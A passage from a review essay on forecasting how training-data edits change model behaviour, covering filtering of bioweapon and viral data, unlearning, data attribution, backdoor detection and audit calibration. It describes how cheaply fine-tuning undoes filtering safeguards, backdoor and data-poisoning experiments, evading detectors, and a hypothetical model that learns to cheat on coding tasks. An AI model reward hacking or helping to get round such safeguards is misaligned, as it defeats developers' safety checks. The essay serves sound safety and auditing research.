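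The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested their knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are related to bioweapons but not dangerous in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version in which they rated each answer without seeing the others. They showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

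In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a much smaller effect from removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained a small language model to recognize harmful documents and dropped those that scored above a threshold. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. Performance on general knowledge, prose, code and harmless science did not get significantly worse.

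The two results are hard to compare because the subjects, filters and models all differed. Anthropic's unfiltered model also did poorly on the subject, while O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs until it scored 50% on WMDP-Bio. Anthropic tried several thresholds and reported the 33% figure for one that worked well, so a new run at the same threshold might do slightly worse.

### Viral proteins and model size

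A third study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), shows how a filter's effect changes with model size. Protein language models read sequences of amino acids instead of words and learn to fill in hidden amino acids. Biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do to a protein, but these predictions could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

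Filtering made every model worse at filling in viral sequences and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. This drop in performance grew with each increase in model size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 without the filter but by only 0.071 with it. For non-viral mutations, the increases were almost equal (0.232 and 0.231).

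Testing the filter only on small models would have missed its effect on larger ones. The filter had no significant effect on mutation prediction in models with up to 150 million parameters, but it lowered the correlation by 0.068 at 650 million and 0.124 at 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies of language models, with up to 1.8 billion and 5 billion parameters, that also found larger effects in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model per size and filter, so the exact figures could change, but the trend appears in all three of their tests.

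The filter's effect also varied widely between viruses. Most of the drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. At 3 billion parameters, the correlation for retrovirus mutations fell by 0.342, while for the influenza family it fell by only 0.018. Retroviruses were also the family whose sequences the unfiltered model predicted best, and in general the filter did the most damage on families the model would otherwise have predicted well. This suggests a simple way to forecast a filter's effect, which is to measure what the unfiltered model can do, because a filter can't remove much else. Because the effect varies by family, a good average result doesn't show that the filter worked on the virus an auditor is worried about.

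### The model as released and the model after adaptation

People who download an open-weight model can train it further, which can undo the effect of filtering its training data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the viral proteins they had withheld and recorded the computation needed to match the unfiltered model. The table converts their figures into dollars at their assumed rate of $4 per hour for an H100 GPU.

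| Parameters | Cost to restore filling in viral sequences | Cost to restore predicting viral mutations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

Even at the top of this range, fine-tuning used about 1.3 billion tokens, compared with 315 billion in pretraining. The researchers expected larger models to need fewer tokens to recover. Larger models learned faster, but they had more to regain and needed more tokens overall. The amount of fine-tuning needed could become a real obstacle to recovery in much larger models, though nobody has tested that.

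*Deep Ignorance* reports much greater resistance. Its filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, over ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining. In a University of Oxford (2025) press release, co-author Stephen Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Maiwald and colleagues later pointed out that one of these attacks takes about ten GPU-hours, or $50.

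They conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. This estimate assumes that the attack restored all of the lost knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant to attacks of up to 10,000 steps. It also leaves out the work of finding suitable text and the skill needed to fine-tune a model. Still, describing the experiment as "10,000 steps" makes the safeguard sound far stronger than describing it as "$50".

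Auditors therefore have to specify which outcome they are predicting. Let f_b(S) be the best score achievable by a model trained on dataset S after someone spends b dollars adapting it. The effect of a filter on the released model is f_0(S′) − f_0(S), where S′ is the filtered dataset. Maiwald and colleagues count an ability as restored when f_b(S′) reaches f_0(S). For their largest model, this happened by b = 79. An accurate forecast of f_0(S′) could therefore mislead a developer who is about to publish the weights, but it might be enough for one whose users can reach the model only through the company's servers and can't fine-tune it.

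Fine-tuning can recover some of the performance lost to filtering without using the withheld data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on measurements of non-viral mutations alone, its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The same fine-tuning improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead.

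A user can also paste the missing information into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's processing of harmful text, prevented this. But when circuit breaking was used alone, fine-tuning quickly undid it, even on harmless Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped against several attacks, but no model withstood fine-tuning together with a passage containing the answer.

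### Retraining tests without a forecast

These studies are all retraining tests, in which researchers trained a model on the edited data and compared it with one trained on the original. None of the researchers published a numerical forecast first. The studies show that withholding a subject can selectively weaken a model's knowledge of it, but not that anyone can predict by how much.

For the Anthropic result, a prediction that accuracy would fall to chance would have been off by 5.8 points, and a prediction of no change would have been off by 2.9. A useful predictor has to beat both of these simple guesses and also predict whether harmless abilities will get worse.

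Some of the researchers' qualitative expectations failed. Chen, Tucker and colleagues compared several classifiers on synthetic documents before using them as filters. The best was a large model with written instructions, which had an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 0.96, against 0.94 for the small fine-tuned one. But when they used the two together to filter pretraining data, the trained model's knowledge of weapons rose slightly instead of falling. The small classifier alone worked better. Accuracy in labelling documents was evidently a poor guide to the effect of removing them, and the researchers suspect this is because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents.

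O'Brien and colleagues correctly expected filtering to reduce the targeted knowledge. They also expected that adding false information about biological threats would strengthen the filter's effect, but fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They guess that the documents familiarized the models with biological language, which helped the models exploit weaknesses in the test. Researchers are more likely to report surprises like this than routine successes, so published examples can't be used to estimate how often expert intuition fails.

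*Deep Ignorance* would be a good test for a predictor, because the team released its models and data. Someone could take the unfiltered model, forecast the filter's effect on each test and check the forecast against the filtered model. The forecast would have to account for the text added as well as the text removed. The researchers kept the number of training tokens constant, so the filtered models saw some of the remaining text twice. Anthropic also replaced the text it removed, using documents from a larger pool.

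The protein study is less useful for this purpose because Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models and data to prevent misuse. Other public tests are scarce. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the work is too expensive for most academic and nonprofit groups, and that AI companies can afford it but reveal little about their pretraining.

### Removing one artist's work

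Withholding a subject means removing most of the documents that could teach it. Granting a request to remove one person's work, by contrast, leaves similar work by other people in the data. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied such removals in diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise.

Retraining a model without each of hundreds of artists in turn would take far too long, so they built a model that makes removal easy. It averages the outputs of several smaller models, each trained on a different part of the data. Suppose there are four small models and six artists, and each artist's work goes to a different pair:

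| Artist | Small models trained on the artist's work |
| --- | --- |
| A | 1 and 2 |
| B | 1 and 3 |
| C | 1 and 4 |
| D | 2 and 3 |
| E | 2 and 4 |
| F | 3 and 4 |

To remove artist A's influence, the researchers switch off models 1 and 2. Models 3 and 4 were not trained on A's work, but between them they were trained on everyone else's. The number of small models needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of artists, so 12 would be enough for the 744 artists in one of their examples.

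Dai and Gifford tested 24 models trained on between 256 and 162,770 images. For each generated image, they removed each artist, person or single picture in turn, kept the random noise the same, and measured the largest change in the output. The more images a model had trained on, the less any one removal changed its output. For one image from a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the most similar training picture was a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work left the generated image largely unchanged.

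The trend is convincing, since it also appeared in 1,280 small models retrained from scratch, each without one image of a handwritten digit. This check matters because, as *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) points out, switching off part of the model to remove an artist also leaves fewer small models than retraining without that artist would.

There is less evidence about artists specifically. Only two of the 24 models used an artist's whole output as the unit to remove, and those two differed in both art collection and amount of data. Dai and Gifford usually use "unattributable" to mean that the largest change was small, not that it was zero. When they used black-and-white digits, for which an exact match is possible, only 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed identical under every removal. They also note that large image models occasionally produce near-copies of training images.

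In the WebWire press release *When AI art has no author*, Dai argues that a piece of data didn't affect an output if removing it leaves the output unchanged. This definition is reasonable for someone deciding whether to remove one artist's work. It doesn't cover near-copies, which may affect the output only as a group, and the paper does not rule out attributing images to larger groups. An earlier preprint, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), also doesn't cover removing several sources at once.

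Dai and Gifford also tested one kind of larger removal, dividing the digits at random into 96 groups and removing a whole group each time. The effect still shrank as the dataset grew. But removing a random group leaves many similar digits in the dataset, so this doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed every digit 7, or every landscape. When a developer removes one source among many similar ones, a sensible default is to predict almost no change in the output. It is harder to predict how much of the similar material must be removed before the output changes.

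### Scoring groups of documents

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues tried to identify which kinds of pretraining text support which abilities. They call this "capability provenance". They used the gradient method TrackStar to estimate how documents influenced a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on four tests, but found the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret.

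They therefore sorted the documents into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and averaged the scores of up to 10,000 documents in each group, about 5.7 million in all. If the errors in the scores were independent, averaging 10,000 scores would make the error a hundred times smaller. Averaging does not remove errors that the documents share, such as a bias towards one style of writing.

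The clearest pattern was that SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, differed from the other three tests, which covered science reasoning and factual knowledge. Its profile across the 576 groups had a correlation of at most 0.22 with any of theirs. Literature and text about social life had a positive average influence on SocialIQA and a negative one on the others. An unusual group, customer-support text about literature, scored highest.

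Even if the effects of individual documents add up, a developer would have to multiply a group's average by its number of documents to estimate the effect of dropping the group. The largest group in the full corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a group with a high average may contain too few documents to matter. The average itself can also be misleading, as it seems to have been for the worked examples in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

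Matlin and colleagues used machine unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget chosen documents, instead of pretraining the model again without those documents. For each topic, they made the model forget either the documents with the highest influence scores or random documents on that topic, and compared the losses in accuracy. The table gives the median extra loss in accuracy from forgetting the high-scoring documents, as reported on the project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026).

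| Test | Extra loss, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| SocialIQA | 1.60 |
| Science and technology knowledge | 0.20 |
| Social-science knowledge | 0.17 |
| Science reasoning | −0.26 |

Only the SocialIQA result is clear. For science reasoning, forgetting random documents did slightly more damage than forgetting the supposedly important ones. Both sets of documents also came from the same topic, so the result shows that the scores can pick out important documents within a topic, but it doesn't test the main claim that they correctly rank literature above software development.

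### Why unlearning is only a stand-in for retraining

Unlearning starts from a model that has already trained on the documents, while retraining builds a new model without them. The unlearned model can score higher or lower than the retrained one. Suppose two encyclopedias, A and B, contain the same facts, and a model trained on both answers 80% of questions about them correctly. Retraining without A might leave the score at 80%, because the facts are still in B. Unlearning A pushes the model to do badly on A's text, and since B's text is nearly the same, the score might fall to 50%. A developer who used unlearning to predict retraining would then expect dropping A to lower the score by 30 points, when it would not lower it at all.

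Unlearning can also remove too little. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes a tool that finds every record by a given author in a training set. After the researchers had a model unlearn those records, they could still extract some of the content. They attribute this to the model having absorbed the knowledge beyond the individual records. The test covered only one run and three authors, so the evidence is limited. In other cases, unlearning hides knowledge that a little fine-tuning brings back.

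*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that data which helped an ability to form may become redundant later in training. Unlearning that data at the end of training might then do little harm, although a model that never had it might have developed differently. The size of the measured effect also depends on how long the unlearning runs and how strongly it protects other abilities. Matlin and colleagues' 1.60 points are therefore not an estimate of how much a model's SocialIQA score would fall if a developer removed the same documents and retrained.

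Researchers can test how well unlearning substitutes for retraining by comparing the two on a small scale. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) did this for image generators in *GUDA*. They trained a model on all of CIFAR-10, made copies that each unlearned one class of images, and compared each copy with a model retrained without that class. Unlearning was about 100 times faster than retraining, and it identified the class that contributed most to an image more reliably than visual similarity or gradient-based scores did.

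They also tested artistic styles with Stable Diffusion, a much larger image generator. In this test, even the retrained models started from the same pretrained model, so the comparison covers only removal from the fine-tuning data. Checking unlearning against removal from pretraining would require pretraining a large model again without the group, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

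## How accurate are the predictions, and what is accuracy measured against?

Datamodels of CIFAR-10 predicted average margins with a correlation above 0.99, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.98 on GPT-2, and Claude's forecasts of spillover between traits had a rank correlation of 0.35. These figures are not comparable across methods and may not hold in an audit, because each depends on which behaviour the researchers measured, which edits they tried, how they retrained and how many runs they averaged. MAGIC, for example, did no better than chance on a much longer run.

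### What counts as removing an example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 fine-tuning examples and wants to know how removing 100 of them would change the refusal rate. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that effects add up, that each of the 100 raises the rate by 0.05 percentage points, and that each of the other 900 raises it by 0.02. Training on all of them raises the rate by 23 points. The developer could remove the 100 in several ways:

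| What the developer does | Rise in refusal rate | Effect of the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trains on the other 900 once, in a shorter run | 18 points | −5 |
| Keeps the run the same length by repeating 100 of the 900 | 20 points | −3 |
| Replaces the 100 with examples that each lower the rate by 0.05 | 13 points | −10 |

A method could predict one of these results exactly and be badly wrong about the others. The order of the data can also affect the result, since deleting an example can move later ones into different batches.

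In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that makes predictions from tables of data. They used 5,000 synthetic tasks and 30,000 steps of four tasks each, so each task came up about 24 times. When they removed 250 tasks, they kept the number of steps the same, so each remaining task came up about 25 times. Their results therefore include the effect of slightly more training on the remaining tasks.

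Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an example's influence has no definite value until researchers specify the behaviour being measured, the change to the example and the training process that follows. They tested how much these choices matter using a logistic regression that classifies pictures of clothing. The model is simple enough that they could compute the effects almost exactly, so approximation error can explain very little of the disagreement between the influence rankings that different choices produce.

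They changed one choice at a time and compared the resulting rankings of 1,000 training examples using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Choice | The two versions compared | Kendall's τ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | Loss, or margin over the strongest wrong class | 0.75 |
| Behaviour | Loss, or raw score for the class | 0.41 |
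| Change to the example | Removal, or a very small extra weight | 0.98 |
| Change to the example | Removal, or an extra weight 10,000 times larger | 0.77 |
| Training process | One further training step, or five | 0.96 |
| Training process | One further training step, or training back to the minimum | 0.04 |

The last row matters most for comparing methods. Simple gradient scores estimate the effect of one more training step, while influence functions estimate where training would end up. The two rankings have a τ of 0.04, which means they agree on only 52% of pairs, barely more than chance. When two such methods disagree, each may still be accurate about the effect it estimates.

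Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small neural network on CIFAR-10 and got similar results, except that removing examples and giving them extra weight produced unrelated rankings. I would not read much into that exception, because the two methods also disagreed about the sign of the effect for around 90% of examples, whereas unrelated measurements should disagree for about half. The network had probably not finished training, so further training shifted the output the same way whichever change they made.

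The kind of edit also affects which selection method works best. Luo and colleagues compared influence scores with a simpler method that ranks examples by how strongly their activations express the behaviour. The two did about equally well when the rewritten responses opposed the behaviour, but influence scores did much better when the new responses supported it. Developers therefore need evidence about the kind of edit they plan to make.

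### The noise ceiling

Because training is random, even a perfect forecast of the average result will miss the result of a single run. The highest score a predictor can get given this randomness is called the noise ceiling.

Researchers can estimate it by training two models on each of many edited datasets, with different random seeds. If the two sets of results have a correlation of r, a perfect predictor of the average would have a correlation of √r with either set. In the notation of Vary and colleagues, who estimated how much of the variation comes from randomness, r = 1/(1 + λ). Their estimates give these ceilings:

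| Setting | λ | Correlation between two runs | Ceiling with one run per dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| First language task | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Second language task | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

A correlation of 0.45 would be close to the maximum achievable on CIFAR-10 but mediocre on either language task. Averaging several runs per dataset raises the maximum achievable correlation, which is useful for comparing methods. But a developer who trains the final model only once is still limited to the single-run maximum.

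MAGIC can exceed these ceilings because its tests fix the random choices, so its scores don't measure how well it would predict a run with a new seed.

Noise also limits what a retraining test can establish about a single edit. Suppose an edit lowers a model's average failure rate from 12% to 9%, and the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between one run with the edit and one without it has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the edit would appear to make the model worse in roughly one comparison in seven. Eight runs of each kind would be needed to reduce the standard error of the estimated difference to 1 point.

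The tabular experiment is an example of this problem. Bouadi and colleagues measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest influence scores lowered ROC-AUC by 0.013. Four random removals of the same size lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The 0.013 drop is probably a real effect, since it is almost three standard deviations from the random average. Removing the lowest-ranked tasks raised ROC-AUC by 0.003. The researchers call this a small improvement, but chance could easily explain it.

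### Average loss and rare behaviours

Most accuracy figures for gradient methods concern the loss or the margin, averaged over many test inputs. Auditors often care about behavior that occurs in one answer in a thousand, and the average can be high even when a method fails completely on such cases. For example, a method that ranks datasets perfectly for 990 test inputs and no better than chance for the other 10 has an LDS of 0.99.

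The average loss over an answer can also be the wrong measure. Suppose a model writes a 50-token answer and a backdoor changes only the last token. That token has a weight of one-fiftieth in the average, so small, irrelevant changes in the other 49 can outweigh the backdoor's effect.

Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions with answers and explanations. In 500 of them, a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context with a wrong answer. In another 500, the same trigger appeared in a different context with the right answer. The researchers then used TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over several checkpoints, to estimate which training examples most affected the planted answer. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for finding the 500 poisoned examples. A random ranking scores about 0.10.

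| Output used for the scores | Area under the curve |
| --- | --- |
| Raw score for the planted answer | 0.87 |
| Margin over the strongest other answer | 0.78 |
| Average loss over the whole response | 0.48 |
| Average loss over the explanation | 0.10 |

With the best output, removing the 500 highest-ranked examples cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%. Removing exactly the poisoned examples cut it to 5.0%. Only about 84% of the highest-ranked examples were poisoned, so about 80 poisoned examples stayed in the data, but the backdoor still rarely worked. Accuracy on clean questions barely changed.

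This is some of the best evidence that gradient scores can find a backdoor and guide its removal. But the result depends heavily on the method. TRAK, LESS and a single-checkpoint gradient comparison scored at most 0.22, whichever output they used. Results also varied between models. TracIn, with its best output, scored 0.86 on Gemma-2-9B-it but only 0.46 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had learned the backdoor less well.

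More importantly, the researchers knew the trigger, the context and the planted answer. When they used test questions without the full combination, no choice of output scored above 0.31. The best output also depended on the kind of corruption. When the corrupted examples had irrelevant explanations instead of wrong answers, the loss on the explanation worked better than the score for the answer. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect therefore can't choose the best output in advance.

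Rare behaviours also take many answers to measure after retraining. If an edit halves a failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, an auditor needs about 24,000 answers from each model before the difference is twice its standard error. That standard error includes only the randomness in sampling answers, and differences between training runs add more uncertainty.

### Do influential examples have the relevant property?

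Auditors may want to read the examples that a method ranks highest and judge whether they explain the behaviour. *Under the Influence* tests whether those examples have the property one would expect, using small GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and find the training sentences that contain it.
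2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences.
3. Keep the test questions that only the first model gets right.
4. Rank the training sentences by their influence on each of these questions, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

For grammar, the researchers used pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked training sentences had the property being tested for sentences such as "There are few cars". The best figure for reflexives such as "himself" was 30%. Keyword search found reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tests. For facts, the best figure was 35% in one collection of text and 26% in Wikipedia.

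A model can still learn something relevant from a sentence without the property, so these percentages are not error rates. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn to prefer "The boy hurt himself". *Under the Influence* cites *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), in which removing such indirect but influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. But some of the high rankings look like artefacts. For facts in Wikipedia, 22% of the top ten were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to rescaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

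Another problem with the results for facts is that the filtered model may have lost many of them by chance. The Wikipedia models were tested on 3,221 facts, and the full model knew 261 that the filtered one did not. Yet accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, or about 100 facts, so the filtered model must have gained about 160 others. The researchers suggest that deleting sentences about Warsaw, for example, stops Warsaw from competing with Prague as the model's answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance could also explain the gains, since the researchers trained each model once and the two saw their data in different orders. If chance produced most of the gains, it probably produced a similar number of the losses. Over half of the 261 facts might then not depend on the deleted sentences, and no method could be expected to trace them there.

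Two other studies show that a training example's relevance does not always match its effect. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate bad advice for qualities such as wrongness, harmfulness and overconfidence. Ratings of wrongness and overconfidence were only moderately correlated with influence, and choosing training examples by these ratings changed the rate of misalignment less than choosing them by influence scores did.

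In the tabular experiment, some tasks contained a misleading shortcut. These tasks appeared among TracIn's top-ranked tasks at 1.81 times their normal share, compared with 1.60 times for the influence function. But removing the influence function's top-ranked tasks had a larger effect. Finding plausible-looking examples is therefore a good reason to run a retraining test, but not a substitute for one.

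### Small models as proxies

Developers often test a change to pretraining data on a small proxy model, hoping that a larger one will respond similarly. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested this by training language models of several sizes on ten datasets. Some datasets came from a single source, such as Wikipedia or books, and others from automatic selection methods. The paper then compared the losses of a 760-million-parameter model to those of proxies with at least 40 million parameters.

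A proxy with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute, predicted the larger model's losses well on most of the six tests. R² was 0.99 on ordinary web text and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. It was 0.89 on a broad mixture of texts and only 0.65 on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a given passage. The smallest proxy, with 40 million parameters, was less reliable on SQuAD and the trivia test TriviaQA.

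Proxies could be informative even when their accuracy was no better than chance. Better data can raise the probability of the right answer long before that answer becomes the most likely one. Developers using a small proxy are therefore better off comparing losses than relying on accuracy.

The high R² values come from comparing very different datasets, which makes prediction easier. If the large model's losses vary across the datasets with a standard deviation of 0.3, an R² of 0.99 still allows a typical error of 0.03. If removing 1% of one dataset changes the loss by 0.01, these results don't show that a proxy would correctly predict even the direction of that change.

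Khaddaj and colleagues also computed TRAK scores on small image classifiers and used them to predict the behaviour of larger ones. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the proxy was 1,000 times smaller, but both scores are low. The researchers attribute the low scores to weaknesses in current methods and to randomness in training, but did not measure how much each contributes.

An edit's effect may also appear only at larger scale and then grow, as it did when researchers filtered viral sequences out of the training data for protein models. Training proxy models of several sizes can reveal such a trend, but only if the effect has appeared by the largest size tested.

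### When the model generates its own data

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, receives rewards for them and trains on the results, so its later training data depends on what it has already learned. Removing one early example changes the model, which would then write different answers.

Suppose a model cheats on 1% of coding tasks, and an early reward for cheating raises this to 3%. Its next 1,000 answers then contain about 30 cheats instead of 10. If an investigator removes the first cheat but keeps the rest of the recorded data, the retrained model still trains on those 30 cheats. If it generated its own answers instead, it would train on about 10. Keeping the later data fixed could therefore greatly understate the effect of the first reward.

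Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, calls the fixed-data version replay. The alternative, recollection, lets the changed learner gather new data. The two are related by

effect with recollection = average effect with replay + Σ q′(c) · F(c)

Here c is a possible sequence of later data, q′(c) is how fast its probability changes as the early example gains weight, and F(c) is the final model's score after training on c. Replay leaves out the sum. For a fixed dataset the sum is zero, so omitting it makes no difference.

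Rege proves that replay and recollection can even give effects with opposite signs, using a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options. This can happen when the learner rarely picks the better option and learns more from a surprising success than from an expected one. An early success makes a later one less surprising, so the learner learns less from the later success when the investigator replays it. Replay therefore makes the early success appear harmful, while recollection also includes the benefit of making the later success more likely.

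More detailed replay doesn't solve the problem in general, because two environments can give identical replay results for every possible sequence of later data and still respond differently when the learner changes. However, an investigator can sometimes recover the effect from records of the original run. This requires that the learner influence later data only through its actions and that the investigator know how likely each action was. The investigator can then give more weight to recorded sequences that the changed learner would have been more likely to produce than the original learner.

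Reinforcement learning with fixed prompts and a fixed grader roughly fits this description. The method still fails if the changed model would generate answers that the original could never have generated. Over a long run, a few sequences may also get nearly all the weight.

Replay becomes a good approximation when the learning rate is small, provided that no action is close to certain or impossible. Safety audits often don't meet that second condition, because the behaviour of most concern often starts out very rare. Rege's results are purely theoretical, so they show that a large gap is possible but not how large it is when real language models are trained.

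*RL-IF* (2026) argues that existing attribution methods for online reinforcement learning mostly compare gradients and don't correspond to a clear counterfactual. It proposes a method that follows an example's influence over more of the run, and reports that using it to select data improves training.

Another approach predicts how common a trait will become, without tracing it to particular examples. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. For example, if flattering answers earn more reward than others, training will tend to make flattery more common, and the model will then train on more flattering answers. Apollo Research reports checking the framework on several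 training pipelines and models. For a developer using reinforcement learning, such a forecast may be more useful than a score for each example, since changing the reward could matter more than deleting any one answer.

### What each kind of predictor has been tested on

Attribution scores can also be wrong because someone has manipulated them. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that one participant in distributed training can inflate its own score without reducing the model's accuracy.

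The table compares the main kinds of predictor. The last column gives the largest model whose behaviour researchers tried to predict or explain in a test with a known answer. The best results may have come from a different model. None of these tests measured a rare behaviour in a large model after pretraining on an edited dataset.

| Kind of predictor | What it needs | What researchers tested it on | Measure | Largest model tested |
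| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Datamodel | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of training runs | Random subsets and targeted removals | Correlation; share of variation explained | 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning only |
| Training-run simulator | Losses recorded during about 20 runs | New runs on examples from the same pool | Rank correlation of final losses | 3 billion, fine-tuning only |
| Influence functions and other gradient scores | One or more trained models, sometimes with checkpoints | Random removals, planted examples, filtering | LDS; precision and recall; behaviour after retraining | 9 billion, fine-tuning only |
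| Metagradient | A deterministic run that can be replayed | Mostly random removals | LDS | About 2 billion, fine-tuning only |
| Average activations (MDF) | The base model and the dataset | Planted preferences and safety data | Predicted and actual rates of behaviour | 32 billion, fine-tuning only |
| Comparison of concepts in preference pairs | The base model, the pairs and a sparse autoencoder | DPO on the Dolci dataset | R² across concepts | 8 billion, DPO only |
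| Language model without special training | A description of the trait and the tests | Spillover between 24 traits | Rank correlation | 120 billion, fine-tuning only |
| Language model trained to forecast | Results of many earlier fine-tuning runs | Bad advice, preferences and beliefs | Gap between predicted and actual grades | 14 billion, fine-tuning only |
| Proxy model | A small training run for each candidate dataset | Ten pretraining datasets | R² between losses | 760 million, pretraining |
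| Unlearning | A trained model and the examples to forget | Image classes and artistic styles | Agreement with retraining on the main contributor | Stable Diffusion, fine-tuning only |

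## How could an audit use a prediction that is sometimes wrong?

A predictor that makes mistakes can still help an auditor decide where to look first. Suppose a developer has 10,000 batches of training data, and 100 of them would make the trained model misbehave. The predictor flags 90% of the harmful batches and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
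| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 15% of the flagged batches are harmful, but that is 15 times the share in the data as a whole. An auditor who examines the 585 flagged batches can find 90 of the harmful ones. An auditor choosing batches at random would have to examine about 9,000 to find that many.

The same predictions can't show that the rest of the data is safe, because ten harmful batches are still in it. An auditor who examined 100 unflagged batches at random would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one of them, and would have to examine about 2,400 to have a 95% chance. A few missed batches may be enough for an attack, since Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with just 250 documents.

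The share of correct flags also depends on how common harmful data is, which the auditor doesn't know. If only 10 batches were harmful, the same predictor would raise about 509 flags, and 9 of them would be correct. The 90% detection rate could also fall, because an attacker with a copy of the predictor could keep changing the poison until it was no longer flagged.

### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, about 20% of the batches it assigns a 20% chance of being harmful should turn out to be harmful. A predictor can rank batches well and still be poorly calibrated.

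*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two formulas for predicting heart disease that ranked patients about equally well, although one overestimated the risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, that formula would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated one. A developer who discards data above some predicted risk could similarly discard too much if the predictions overestimate the risk.

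To check predictions of effect size, the auditor can retrain the model for each edit in a sample, plot the actual effects against the predicted ones and fit a straight line. Ideally the line has a slope of 1 and passes through zero. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

Wang and colleagues' forecasts for their four safety datasets on Qwen3-14B do badly on this check. The average predicted rise in unsafe answers was 6.6 percentage points, and the average actual rise was 4.2. The slope is about −0.2, because the two datasets with the largest predicted rises had the smallest actual ones. But four datasets are too few to judge a method. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve, and consider it reasonable to check only the intercept and slope when there are fewer.

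Calibration can also fail in a new setting. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a formula developed where a disease is common may overestimate the risk where it is rare. A predictor tuned on datasets with 10% planted poison could also overestimate risk on ordinary data.

### Testing what the predictor did not flag

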